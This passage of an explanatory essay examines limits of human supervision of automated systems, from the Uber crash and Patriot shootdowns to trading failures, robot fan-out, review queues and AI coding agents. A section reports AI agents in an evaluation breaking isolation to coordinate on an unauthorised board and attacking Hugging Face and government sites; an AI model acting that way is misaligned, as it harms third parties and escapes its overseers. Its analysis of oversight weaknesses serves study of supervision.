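The Volvo that Uber had converted had its own automatic emergency braking, which could have reacted sooner, but Uber had switched it off because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her without the driver's help in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, though a British research organisation also reported good results from a test-track reconstruction.

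The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system on. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Uber counted on her to make up for the software's limitations but didn't make sure that she was watching. It had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings.

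### A minute to decide on a missile

Missile crews often have more time than drivers, but they may be under attack. The American air-defence system Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them partly by how they fly, and launches missiles at those it classifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode a person has to approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it.

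During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence (2004), in its summary of the board of inquiry into the loss of Tornado ZG710, reported that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. The battery had also sent a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the equipment on the Tornado had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

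A minute is more than twenty times a driver's average take-over time, and far longer than anyone needs to see a symbol on a screen and press a button. The crew had trouble finding out whether the symbol was right. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were broad because they covered many types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general and covered little about how to spot a false alarm.

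Time still played some part. Investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew couldn't know that, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. In the example of an AI agent that asks before deleting a database, a supervisor who isn't sure can simply withhold approval, whereas the Patriot crew had to decide before the supposed missile arrived, and withholding approval was also dangerous.

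The second loss is harder to blame on a lack of time for judgement. On 2 April 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an order had been given to ready the launchers. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. In this account, the people who gave the order didn't realise that they were deciding to launch. A clear display of what the system would do next could have helped them more than an extra minute.

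Misplaced trust contributed to both cases, though it wasn't simply carelessness. The *Report of the Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (Defense Science Board, 2005), from a panel that advises the Pentagon, described a largely automatic way of operating in which crews had learned to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed to face. But in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

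Because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles, even a very good classifier would produce unreliable alarms. Suppose it mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000 and never missed a real missile. It would raise about 4 false alarms alongside 9 true ones, so almost a third of its warnings would be wrong. A crew member who knew the system was right about 99.99 per cent of aircraft might reasonably, but mistakenly, conclude that a warning was almost certainly genuine. (The real error rate isn't known in this form, and one sortie could pass several batteries, each of which could make a mistake.) Counting the nine missiles and the two aircraft shot down, two of eleven Patriot engagements were against aircraft.

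John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the US Army for decades, later studied the human side of the shootings. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he criticised the Army's uncritical trust in automation and its reliance on routine drills. Drills make crews faster at following a procedure but don't teach them to doubt what the screen shows. Hawley argued that people who supervise an automated system need more expertise than people who operate a simpler one by hand, because they have to judge when the automation can't handle a situation. The Defense Science Board similarly wanted operators to be more involved, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training.

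Hawley's advice works only if the crew has time to use its expertise. An expert who doubts a classification must check it, perhaps with another radar or someone on the radio, and that takes longer than trusting it. In the Tornado case, a minute might have been enough with a working link to the rest of the air-defence network. A minute probably wouldn't be enough against a dozen incoming missiles, which is the situation the automatic mode exists for. It is hard to say how much the lack of time alone was to blame, because a better connected crew could have made far better use of the same minute.

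### Price crashes that nobody could have watched

Computers make many of the trades on modern stock exchanges, and they react to each other within thousandths of a second. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched records of US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for very fast jumps. They counted a crash when a price fell at least ten times without rising and lost more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when a price rose in the same way. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day across the whole market.

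In one example from Johnson and colleagues, a share price fell by 14 per cent in 25 milliseconds. A common computer screen, which shows 60 images per second, would have displayed one or two new images in that time. As a benchmark for human response, they used the roughly 650 milliseconds that a chess grandmaster needs to realise that she is in trouble. Most people can press a button within about a quarter of a second of seeing a light come on, so some of the longer events would have left time for a quick reaction, but not for finding out why the price was falling and deciding whether to act.

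Even a supervisor who needed no time to understand or decide could not act before the 25-millisecond crash was over, because nerve signals and the movement of a finger take longer than that. Training, better displays and closer attention would not change this.

The study's count of fast events does not show what caused them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that crowds of competing algorithms produce them, and that a different pattern of behaviour sets in at timescales shorter than the human response time. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, attributed most of the crashes they examined to a type of large order that takes the available shares on several exchanges at once. A person can decide to place such an order, even if the crash that follows is too fast for anyone to react to.

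A crash lasting a fraction of a second may not do lasting harm. Many of these prices recovered almost immediately, and US exchanges can cancel trades made at clearly wrong prices, so people can still intervene long after the crash is over. But cancellation rules cover only large errors. If a smaller dip triggers an investor's automatic sell order, the sale stands. Some exchanges also halt trading after sharp moves, which gives people more time to respond.

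### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital had far more time and still lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (2013), in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traced the loss to a mistake in a software update. Knight had prepared new code for the system that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

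Knight's system takes a customer's order, splits it into smaller ones and sends these out until it has bought or sold the right number of shares. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed shares, so the old function no longer detected when an order was complete. The new code reused the marker that had once switched on the old function. When trading opened at 9.30, orders with that marker reached the eighth server, which kept sending out small orders even after the customers' orders were complete.

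In about 45 minutes, Knight's system responded to 212 customer orders with more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades per second. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. Nobody could have stopped each trade individually, but the harm built up gradually, and stopping the system after five minutes would presumably have saved Knight most of the money.

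The staff saw that something was wrong and looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly. This was understandable, because the new code was what had changed that morning, and going back to the last working version is often sensible. But it left the old function exposed on all eight servers, and the seven that had been working properly began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

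Starting at about 8.01, 89 minutes before trading opened and the first faulty trade went through, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Counting from the first email, staff had more than two hours to intervene but, like Wiener's factory owner, didn't know at first that they needed to act.

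Drivers spend most of their response time seeing, working out what to do and moving. At Knight Capital, the staff spent nearly all of theirs trying to understand the problem, and they got it wrong. If they had worked twice as fast, they might simply have removed the good code sooner. More time would have helped only if they had found the right explanation before the firm ran out of money.

Knight's staff could also have cut the order system off from the exchanges as soon as the trades looked wrong, and searched for the fault afterwards. Knight would have lost business and perhaps angered some customers, and in the first minutes nobody could be sure that the problem was serious enough to justify that. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in such a situation, and faulted it for lacking adequate limits to block the orders automatically.

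Bainbridge's advice on shutdowns fits Knight better than it fits the car or the missile battery. A trading firm can usually disconnect without physical danger, so a supervisor can act on a suspicion. An operator in a moving car can also brake on a suspicion, at some risk of being hit from behind, but only if she is looking at the road. The Patriot crew couldn't safely do nothing while they investigated. In the 25-millisecond price crash, a person couldn't have ordered a stop in time, however little stopping would have cost.

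## What changes when one person must watch many machines or many copies?

The drivers, the missile crews and Knight's staff each had one system to deal with. A supervisor who could respond in time to any one machine may still fail when she has fifty, because the other forty-nine keep working while she attends to one. This limit remains even when she doesn't have to react quickly. Suppose a hundred AI agents each ask her to approve a step and will wait as long as necessary. If each request takes six minutes to check, she has ten hours of work, and twenty requests remain at the end of an eight-hour day. If the agents send another hundred every day, the backlog grows by twenty requests a day.

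### How many robots one person can serve

Robotics researchers use the term *fan-out* for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot can carry on without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort (*IE*) is roughly the time a person spends on each contact, and thinking usually takes up more of it than moving the controls. Each robot therefore needs a share *IE*/(*IE* + *NT*) of the person's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

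$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{IE + NT}{IE}$$

If a robot can work alone for five minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can supervise 330/30 = 11 such robots, a number called the fan-out. Halving the attention to 15 seconds raises the fan-out to 21, and so does doubling the neglect time to ten minutes. But if the robot drives twice as fast, it reaches the next obstacle in half the time, so its neglect time falls to 150 seconds and the fan-out to 6. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, though it then gets less done.

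Measured fan-outs are often around ten. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for supervising drones, reports from pilot studies that each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these contacts were take-offs after charging, which took about 5 seconds each. The others were either taking manual control, which took about 38 seconds, or replanning a route, which took about 51. The average contact must therefore have lasted between 22 and 28 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 9 to 12. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested the equation with simulated robots in a search task. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about 8. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that put the number at 8 to 12.

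The formula tends to overestimate fan-out, because interaction effort grows with the number of robots. The operator has to remember what each one was doing, and short-term memory holds only a few items. If she needs an extra 30 seconds to recall this each time she returns to a robot, the fan-out in the first example drops from 11 to 6. Robots can also get in each other's way, so that adding another achieves nothing even if the operator has time for it.

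For supervision, neglect time has a more serious weakness. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot can be closing in on its target quickly while driving into a dead end. Its performance looks fine, so by this measure it needs no attention. If machines don't reliably report their own faults, the supervisor has to look at each of them often enough to catch a fault within the intervention window. Suppose she checks *N* machines in rotation. In the worst case, a fault appears just after she has looked away, and she must get through the whole round before she sees it:

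$$N \times t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{rest}} < T_{\text{window}}$$

Here *t*<sub>check</sub> is the time she needs to look at one machine, and *t*<sub>rest</sub> is the time she needs to understand, decide and act after seeing the fault. With 10 seconds per look, 20 seconds for the rest and a window of two minutes, she can watch nine machines. If the machines work twice as fast and the window shrinks to one minute, she can watch three. Doubling the speed reduces the number she can watch by two-thirds because she still needs 20 seconds to respond.

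### A hundred robots and one commander

In November 2021, one person at a time commanded swarms of about a hundred robots in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. This was the last field exercise of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

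The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and gave orders to groups of robots. For a typical order, such as surveying a building, the software chose suitable drones or ground robots nearby, which planned their own routes. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* (2024), Adams compares the commander to a quarterback selecting a play and says nobody could drive so many vehicles individually. Giving orders to groups allowed one person to exceed the usual fan-out of about ten. If an order takes a minute to give and keeps twenty robots working for five minutes, each robot takes three seconds of the commander's time, and the fan-out formula gives (300 + 3)/3 = 101 robots.

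The researchers recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. An algorithm combined these into a workload estimate every five seconds. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates reached the threshold for overload, or about 3.1 per cent (the paper gives 3.2).

The number of robots doesn't explain when the overload occurred. The longest stretch, a little over four minutes, came on a day when the radio network kept failing and the team had switched to 30 simulated vehicles. On the day important visitors came, 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes reached the overload threshold, compared with under 5 per cent after they left. The commander normally waited for blocked robots to free themselves, but began to intervene earlier when the visitors were watching. One of the commanders said he felt "red lined" when he couldn't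 trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them one by one. At one point he had to select only simulated drones from a list that also contained real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area.

The result is less general than the paper's title suggests. The study had only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system. The researchers couldn't fit an eye tracker with the headset, so they took the visual workload from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft, although they expected vision to be a main part of the job. Other people swapped batteries and watched for danger in the field. The robots identified people and bombs from printed tags, which are far easier to recognise than the real things, and Adams and colleagues expect that even a few live video feeds would add to the workload. Above all, the study measured how busy the commanders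 were and whether they could carry out missions, not how often they would have noticed one robot among a hundred doing something it shouldn't.

### When requests queue up

Machines that ask for help don't take turns. Over any long period, a team of reviewers can keep up only if

$$\text{requests per hour} \times \text{hours per review} < \text{number of reviewers}$$

If machines send 120 requests per hour and each takes two minutes to review, the requests create four hours of work every hour, so four reviewers aren't quite enough. Reviewers need some spare capacity because requests bunch together by chance. The table shows the average wait for a single reviewer who needs two minutes per request on average. The wait is the average review time multiplied by *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of her time that she is busy. This is the standard formula for a queue in which requests arrive independently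 at random and some take much longer than others.

| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes |
| 30 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

This wait is part of the response time. If a request must be answered within five minutes, a reviewer who is busy 80 per cent of the time will often be too late, even though the request needs only two minutes of work. Managers who see her idle for a fifth of the day may well conclude she could take on more machines.

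A low average workload can mislead in the same way. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots to handle objects such as test tubes and brushes, recorded how much human help one robot needed and estimated that ten would occupy an operator for 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages put no upper limit on waiting times or on how many robots might need help at once. It proposes pausing only the robot that is waiting, but hasn't tested this. Pausing suits a robot at a workbench, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction blocks traffic.

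### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a person to confirm their assessment of the situation. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers, and Waymo eventually suspended the service.

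Waymo doesn't say how many requests there were or how many people answered them, but some assumed figures show why the timing matters. If one crossing in ten led to a request and each took 30 seconds to answer, the day's requests would have taken less than six hours of work. One person could have handled them if they had arrived evenly over ten hours. If they had all arrived within one hour, answering them in that hour would have taken six people working with almost no breaks.

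The table above assumes that requests are independent, but requests from copies of the same software often aren't. When traffic lights go dark, human drivers each deal with it somehow, but a thousand cars running the same software are likely to need help from the same office at the same time. Adding staff would help, but if a company hired enough people for the worst day, most of them would have little to do on other days, and Bainbridge's point about watching for rare events would apply to them.

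Cars also block each other, so the order in which remote staff respond to them matters. According to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free a particular car before the next could move. This is hard to arrange if remote staff treat each car as a separate case. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" here rather than a fault in the cars' software.

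The people who answered the requests were providing *remote assistance*, in which a person answers a question or suggests a route while the car's own software steers and brakes. In *remote driving*, a person steers and brakes over a data connection. Olsen and Goodrich put the neglect time of a remotely driven vehicle near zero, so a remote driver has a fan-out of about one. Any delay in the connection is also dangerous while the car is moving. A few remote assistants can serve a large fleet because each car rarely needs them, so the company is short of staff when every car needs help at once.

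Waymo responded mainly by having its cars request confirmation from remote staff less often. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in the early days and was now adapting them to the size of the fleet, by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively. This shortens the queue by removing some of the human checks. Whether it makes the cars less safe depends largely on how often remote staff corrected a car, and Waymo gives no figure for that.

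### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents that write software produce the same kind of queue in an office, because many of them stop and ask before they run a command or change a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of automation bias, because attentive users would approve just as many if 93 per cent of the requests were harmless. To find out whether people are checking, one has to know how many of the approved requests they should have refused.

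Developers who run many agents may not check each request carefully, because requests can arrive too quickly. If a developer runs ten agents and each asks for permission every three minutes, a request arrives every 18 seconds on average. Someone reading at average speed can read about 70 words in that time, with no time left to think about them.

Many users stop approving individual steps. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, and the interruptions suggest that at least some of them were still watching. Anthropic responded to the large number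 of approval requests by letting software decide many of them.

### Reviewing what AI agents write

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a *pull request*, which a colleague can review before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a company with a mandate to double output. After the mandate, the typical pull request written with AI was 66 lines long, compared with 41 for others.

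The results are less alarming than the title. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed flat, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers submitted 1.8 times as many changes as before, but only 1.4 times as many reversals. After the mandate, AI-written changes received about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes and took 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging, so reviewers were not simply approving the AI's work.

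However, the company kept pace by sending work around the human reviewers, not by getting them to review faster. Late in the study it began to use AI review and automatic approval. The study cautions that the merge rate is then a poor measure of quality, because the approval process has changed. Reversals are a better measure, but they count only the faults that somebody noticed. A change that broke the login page would probably be reversed within the hour, while a security hole might go unnoticed for years. The number of reversals still rose by 40 per cent, which matters to anyone who has to deal with the failures.

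Evidence from open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the merged changes people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than changes made by humans. More comments can mean that reviewers paid closer attention or that they found more to object to.

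*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of volume. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes made without AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes made with AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so AI use itself doesn't seem to reduce review. For contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", apparently people running many agents, the rate dropped below 30 per cent. Their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were common, so part of the difference predates the agents.

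By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 per cent of their early 2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46 per cent for changes made without it. Reviewers may be spreading the same attention over far more code, which would leave less for changes made without AI too. But the figure would also fall if changes became longer and included a lot of routine code, even if reviewers read just as carefully.

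### Half a million lines in eleven days

In July 2026 Jarred Sumner described an extreme case, moving Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun, which Sumner created, is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, four groups of 16 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, or roughly three lines per second. The entire port took 11 days.

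SmartBear, a company that sells software-testing tools, advises reviewers to read no more than 500 lines per hour. At that rate, Sumner would have needed 1,071 hours to read 535,496 lines, or nearly 27 working weeks of 40 hours. The finished pull request added more than a million lines, which would have taken at least 2,000 hours, or 50 weeks. To read them all within the 11 days, Sumner would have needed at least 23 people reading for eight hours a day.

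In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Sumner says he spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents' work, reading their outputs for problems and telling Claude to change the procedure when he found one. Two AI reviews also checked each set of changes. He also had a test suite that worked regardless of the programming language and contained a million assertions (statements about what the program should do in a given case).

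One engineer could supervise so much work mainly because of the tests. The old program already did what the new one should do, so a failed test revealed an error without anyone having to read the code. Bainbridge's operator has the same advantage when a gauge shows that the pressure is over the limit. A program written from scratch has no such predecessor, so its supervisor must first decide what counts as correct. Even for Bun, the tests can catch only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for.

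### How supervising agents weakens the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the supervisor's abilities, which the discussion so far has treated as constant while the workload grew.

Supervision suffers partly because people tire. The user of an AI agent must judge whether each step is safe, keep track of the plan and foresee side effects, all while finishing their own task. After many harmless requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Supervision also suffers because people lose skill, as Bainbridge described in plant operators, and a beginner who starts out with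 agents may never acquire it.

Tired reviewers could also make the AI itself worse. Companies train models partly on human feedback and may treat approval as a sign of success. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make careless approval even more likely. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this loop is possible but don't claim to have observed it.

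Research on automation since Bainbridge's paper gives some support to the point about fading skills, but the evidence on AI is thinner. It includes developers' accounts of their own boredom and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding falls far short of showing that someone has become worse at stopping a faulty agent. Critics could reply that people will adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't settle how much people can learn with practice. Studies that follow the same supervisors over a long period would help more than comparisons with search engines.

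Mitchell and colleagues propose fairly practical remedies. Users can record their own recommendation before seeing the agent's. An agent can finish a meaningful unit of work and present all the changes together instead of in twenty fragments. Employers can give supervisors breaks, rotate them between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and avoid choosing supervisors who gain from a quick approval. To see whether supervision still works, an employer can check whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same, or plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start trying to score well on the measures instead of reviewing carefully.

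Planting errors among the requests would measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, which the 93 per cent approval rate does not. That rate is probably harmless if a reviewer catches nine out of ten planted errors, but not if the reviewer catches only one in ten.

However, most of these remedies make the queue longer. If recording an opinion first adds one minute to a two-minute review, the same flow of requests needs 50% more reviewers. Breaks and rotation also take reviewers away from the queue. An employer who adopts these remedies without hiring more people or running fewer agents will increase the backlog, which pushes reviewers back towards quick approval. Presenting work in batches is an exception because it can both save time and improve judgement.

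### Twelve hundred agents and one message board

When machines communicate, watching each one separately isn't enough. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 took part in the attack.

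One person reading 70,000 items at 30 seconds each would need 583 hours, or more than 14 working weeks. The number of possible connections between agents grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 1,200 form 719,400. A supervisor who reads one agent's record may find an instruction that makes no sense until she knows which other agent sent it.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. This was nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

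Volume alone is a weak explanation for this delay. When more than half of the copies are doing something wrong, a small sample is enough to find it. If a supervisor had picked five of the 1,200 agents at random, the chance that at least one had joined the attack would have been

$$1 - \left(\frac{500}{1200}\right)^5 \approx 98.7\%$$

She would still have had to look at the right part of the record and understand it. Sampling is a good way to find behaviour that many copies share, but it usually misses a rare exception. If only one agent in 1,200 had misbehaved, a sample of five would have included it about once in 240 attempts.

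Other cases took longer to surface. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites during the summer. The case involving a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, came to light about two months late. After that long, a supervisor can still investigate and make repairs, but any chance to intervene has probably passed.

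### What "switching it off" means

Stopping a single machine usually means cutting its power or ending its program. To stop many copies, somebody first has to know where they all are. If a supervisor sends a stop command to each of 1,200 agents, and each command independently works 99.9 per cent of the time, an average of 1.2 agents keep running and the chance of stopping them all is only about 30 per cent (0.999<sup>1200</sup>). Management software in data centres also often restarts programs that have stopped unexpectedly, so the supervisor may have to disable that software first.

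Cutting off something that all the copies need is usually better. If every agent sends its requests to one model service, the operator of that service can refuse them all. An administrator can also cancel the passwords and digital keys that give the agents access to other systems. Either step takes one decision instead of 1,200, but it also stops the useful agents, including any that are halfway through a delicate operation such as moving a customer's records. Supervisors may hesitate for that reason, as Knight's staff did with a single system. Stopping the agents also doesn't undo what they have already started, so a task that an agent scheduled for the next morning will still run unless someone finds and deletes it.

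Physical machines need somewhere to stop. During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, because switching them off would have left them standing in the road. It then brought them back to its depots in waves. At Fort Campbell, drones of one older model began falling in strong wind almost as soon as a mission had started. The commander's display wasn't receiving the drones' positions, and the first attempts to recall them all came about six minutes after launch. Because the drones were alike, they failed together, and the commander had to recall them just when the connection was at its worst.

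Which copies a supervisor can stop also depends on who runs them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that a single organisation governs, agents that share an environment under agreed rules, and agents that operate on the open internet. In the first setting, one organisation has authority over every agent. Once its agents deal with those of other companies, it can stop its own but needs the other companies' cooperation to stop the rest. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download can withdraw its own service and still have no way to stop the copies on other people's computers.

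## Can a person supervise a machine whose body and senses they do not share?

A supervisor with plenty of time and only one machine to watch can still misjudge it, because the machine may be in another place, may sense its surroundings through instruments she can't read directly, and may fail in ways no human colleague would. Remote driving is a useful first case because researchers can vary how much what the operator sees differs from the view through a windscreen.

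### Driving from another room

A person in a driving seat has a field of view of about 180 degrees, hears the tyres and feels the car lean, while a remote driver mostly has pictures on a screen. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) used a simulator with three monitors that covered 135 degrees. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026), people remotely drove a real car-sized vehicle whose cameras sat 60 centimetres above the ground and took 15 pictures per second. At 50 km/h, a car with such cameras would travel almost a metre between pictures.

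The pictures also arrive late, and the driver's commands take time to reach the car. During the total delay, the car travels a distance of

$$d = v \times t_{\text{delay}}$$

| Total delay | At 15 km/h | At 50 km/h | At 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.2 m | 0.7 m | 1.4 m |
| 150 ms | 0.6 m | 2.1 m | 4.2 m |
| 250 ms | 1.0 m | 3.5 m | 6.9 m |
| 500 ms | 2.1 m | 6.9 m | 13.9 m |
| 700 ms | 2.9 m | 9.7 m | 19.4 m |

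In an emergency, the distance a car travels during a delay adds to the distance it covers while the driver reacts and the brakes work. At 20 metres per second, a delay of 250 milliseconds would use up the 5 metres that the driver in the first example had to spare.

Delay causes a different problem in steering, which relies on constant small corrections. The driver turns the wheel, sees no change, turns it further, and then finds the car has turned too far. She corrects this using another old picture, and the car begins to weave. Many operators therefore make a small movement, wait to see the result, and then make the next. The engineer William Ferrell described this "move and wait" strategy in 1965 in people controlling a mechanical arm. The strategy is safe but slow, since every movement adds a wait. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so a job there that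 needs ten movements includes about 26 seconds of waiting.

Short delays seem to do little harm. In the experiment by Musicant and colleagues, 29 participants drove through a simulated town with delays of 50 and 150 milliseconds. The longer delay had no significant effect on their speed, errors or workload. But there were three crashes in the 29 drives at 150 milliseconds and none at 50, and a study this small could easily miss a real increase. In *Effects of simulated time delay on teleoperators' performance in inter-urban conditions*, Musicant, Botzer and Shoval (2023) tested 72 people at higher speeds. Participants performed significantly worse with a delay of 250 milliseconds than with one of 50, and sharp steering was already more common at 150.

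Longer delays impair driving much more. In a simulator experiment by Brudnak, summarised in the 2025 study, a 500-millisecond delay made drivers 30 per cent slower, and they still strayed about two and a half times as far from the path as they did without it.

These experiments probably understate the difficulty on a real mobile network, because they kept the delay constant. *The Predictive Corridor* (Graf, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which people coped better with a constant delay than with a varying one. A remote assistant who only answers a car's requests for guidance doesn't steer it, so she avoids the weaving. But the picture she sees is just as delayed and narrow, and she may have to judge from it whether a junction is clear.

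### Sensor readings turned into pictures

Many machines navigate with other sensors besides cameras. A lidar sensor, for example, sends out laser pulses and measures how far they travel before something reflects them, which produces a cloud of points in space. People can look at this cloud only after software has coloured it, chosen a viewpoint and removed whatever its designers considered clutter. Kuczma and colleagues filtered out the ground, using a height threshold of 20 centimetres, to avoid overloading their drivers. A plank on the road could disappear along with the ground. If a self-driving car braked for the plank, a supervisor with this display would see it stop for no apparent reason and might well tell it to carry on.

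Kuczma and colleagues had 18 participants each drive around a course of cones in a car park using a camera view, a lidar view and a combination of the two. The lidar view was the hardest to use, with laps averaging 168 seconds, compared with 149 for the camera and 144 for the combination. Yet drivers stopped closer to a line with the lidar view (28 centimetres away) than with the camera (45 centimetres), probably because distances are hard to judge in a flat picture. A translated display can therefore make one feature clearer but the whole scene harder to understand.

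Only the difference in lap time between the combined view and the lidar view was statistically significant. Kuczma and colleagues write that the combined view "maximizes safety margins", but their drivers hit slightly more obstacles with it than with the camera alone (1.6 per lap against 1.5), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also removed about 7 per cent of the measurements as outliers. This is common practice, but the extreme runs may be the ones that matter for safety.

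An earlier study, Boker and Lanir's *Bird's Eye View Effect on Situational Awareness in Remote Driving* (2023), found that adding a view from above didn't improve people's awareness of the scene and sometimes made important features harder to perceive. Kuczma and colleagues point out that those participants only watched, whereas their own drove. That may explain the disagreement, but a supervisor also spends most of her time watching, so Boker and Lanir's result is probably the better guide to her job.

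Simplified pictures can work well if they keep what the viewer needs. *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes* reports two experiments with images in which software had coloured in selected types of object. People often perceived hazards in these images as well as in a realistic view, and sometimes better.
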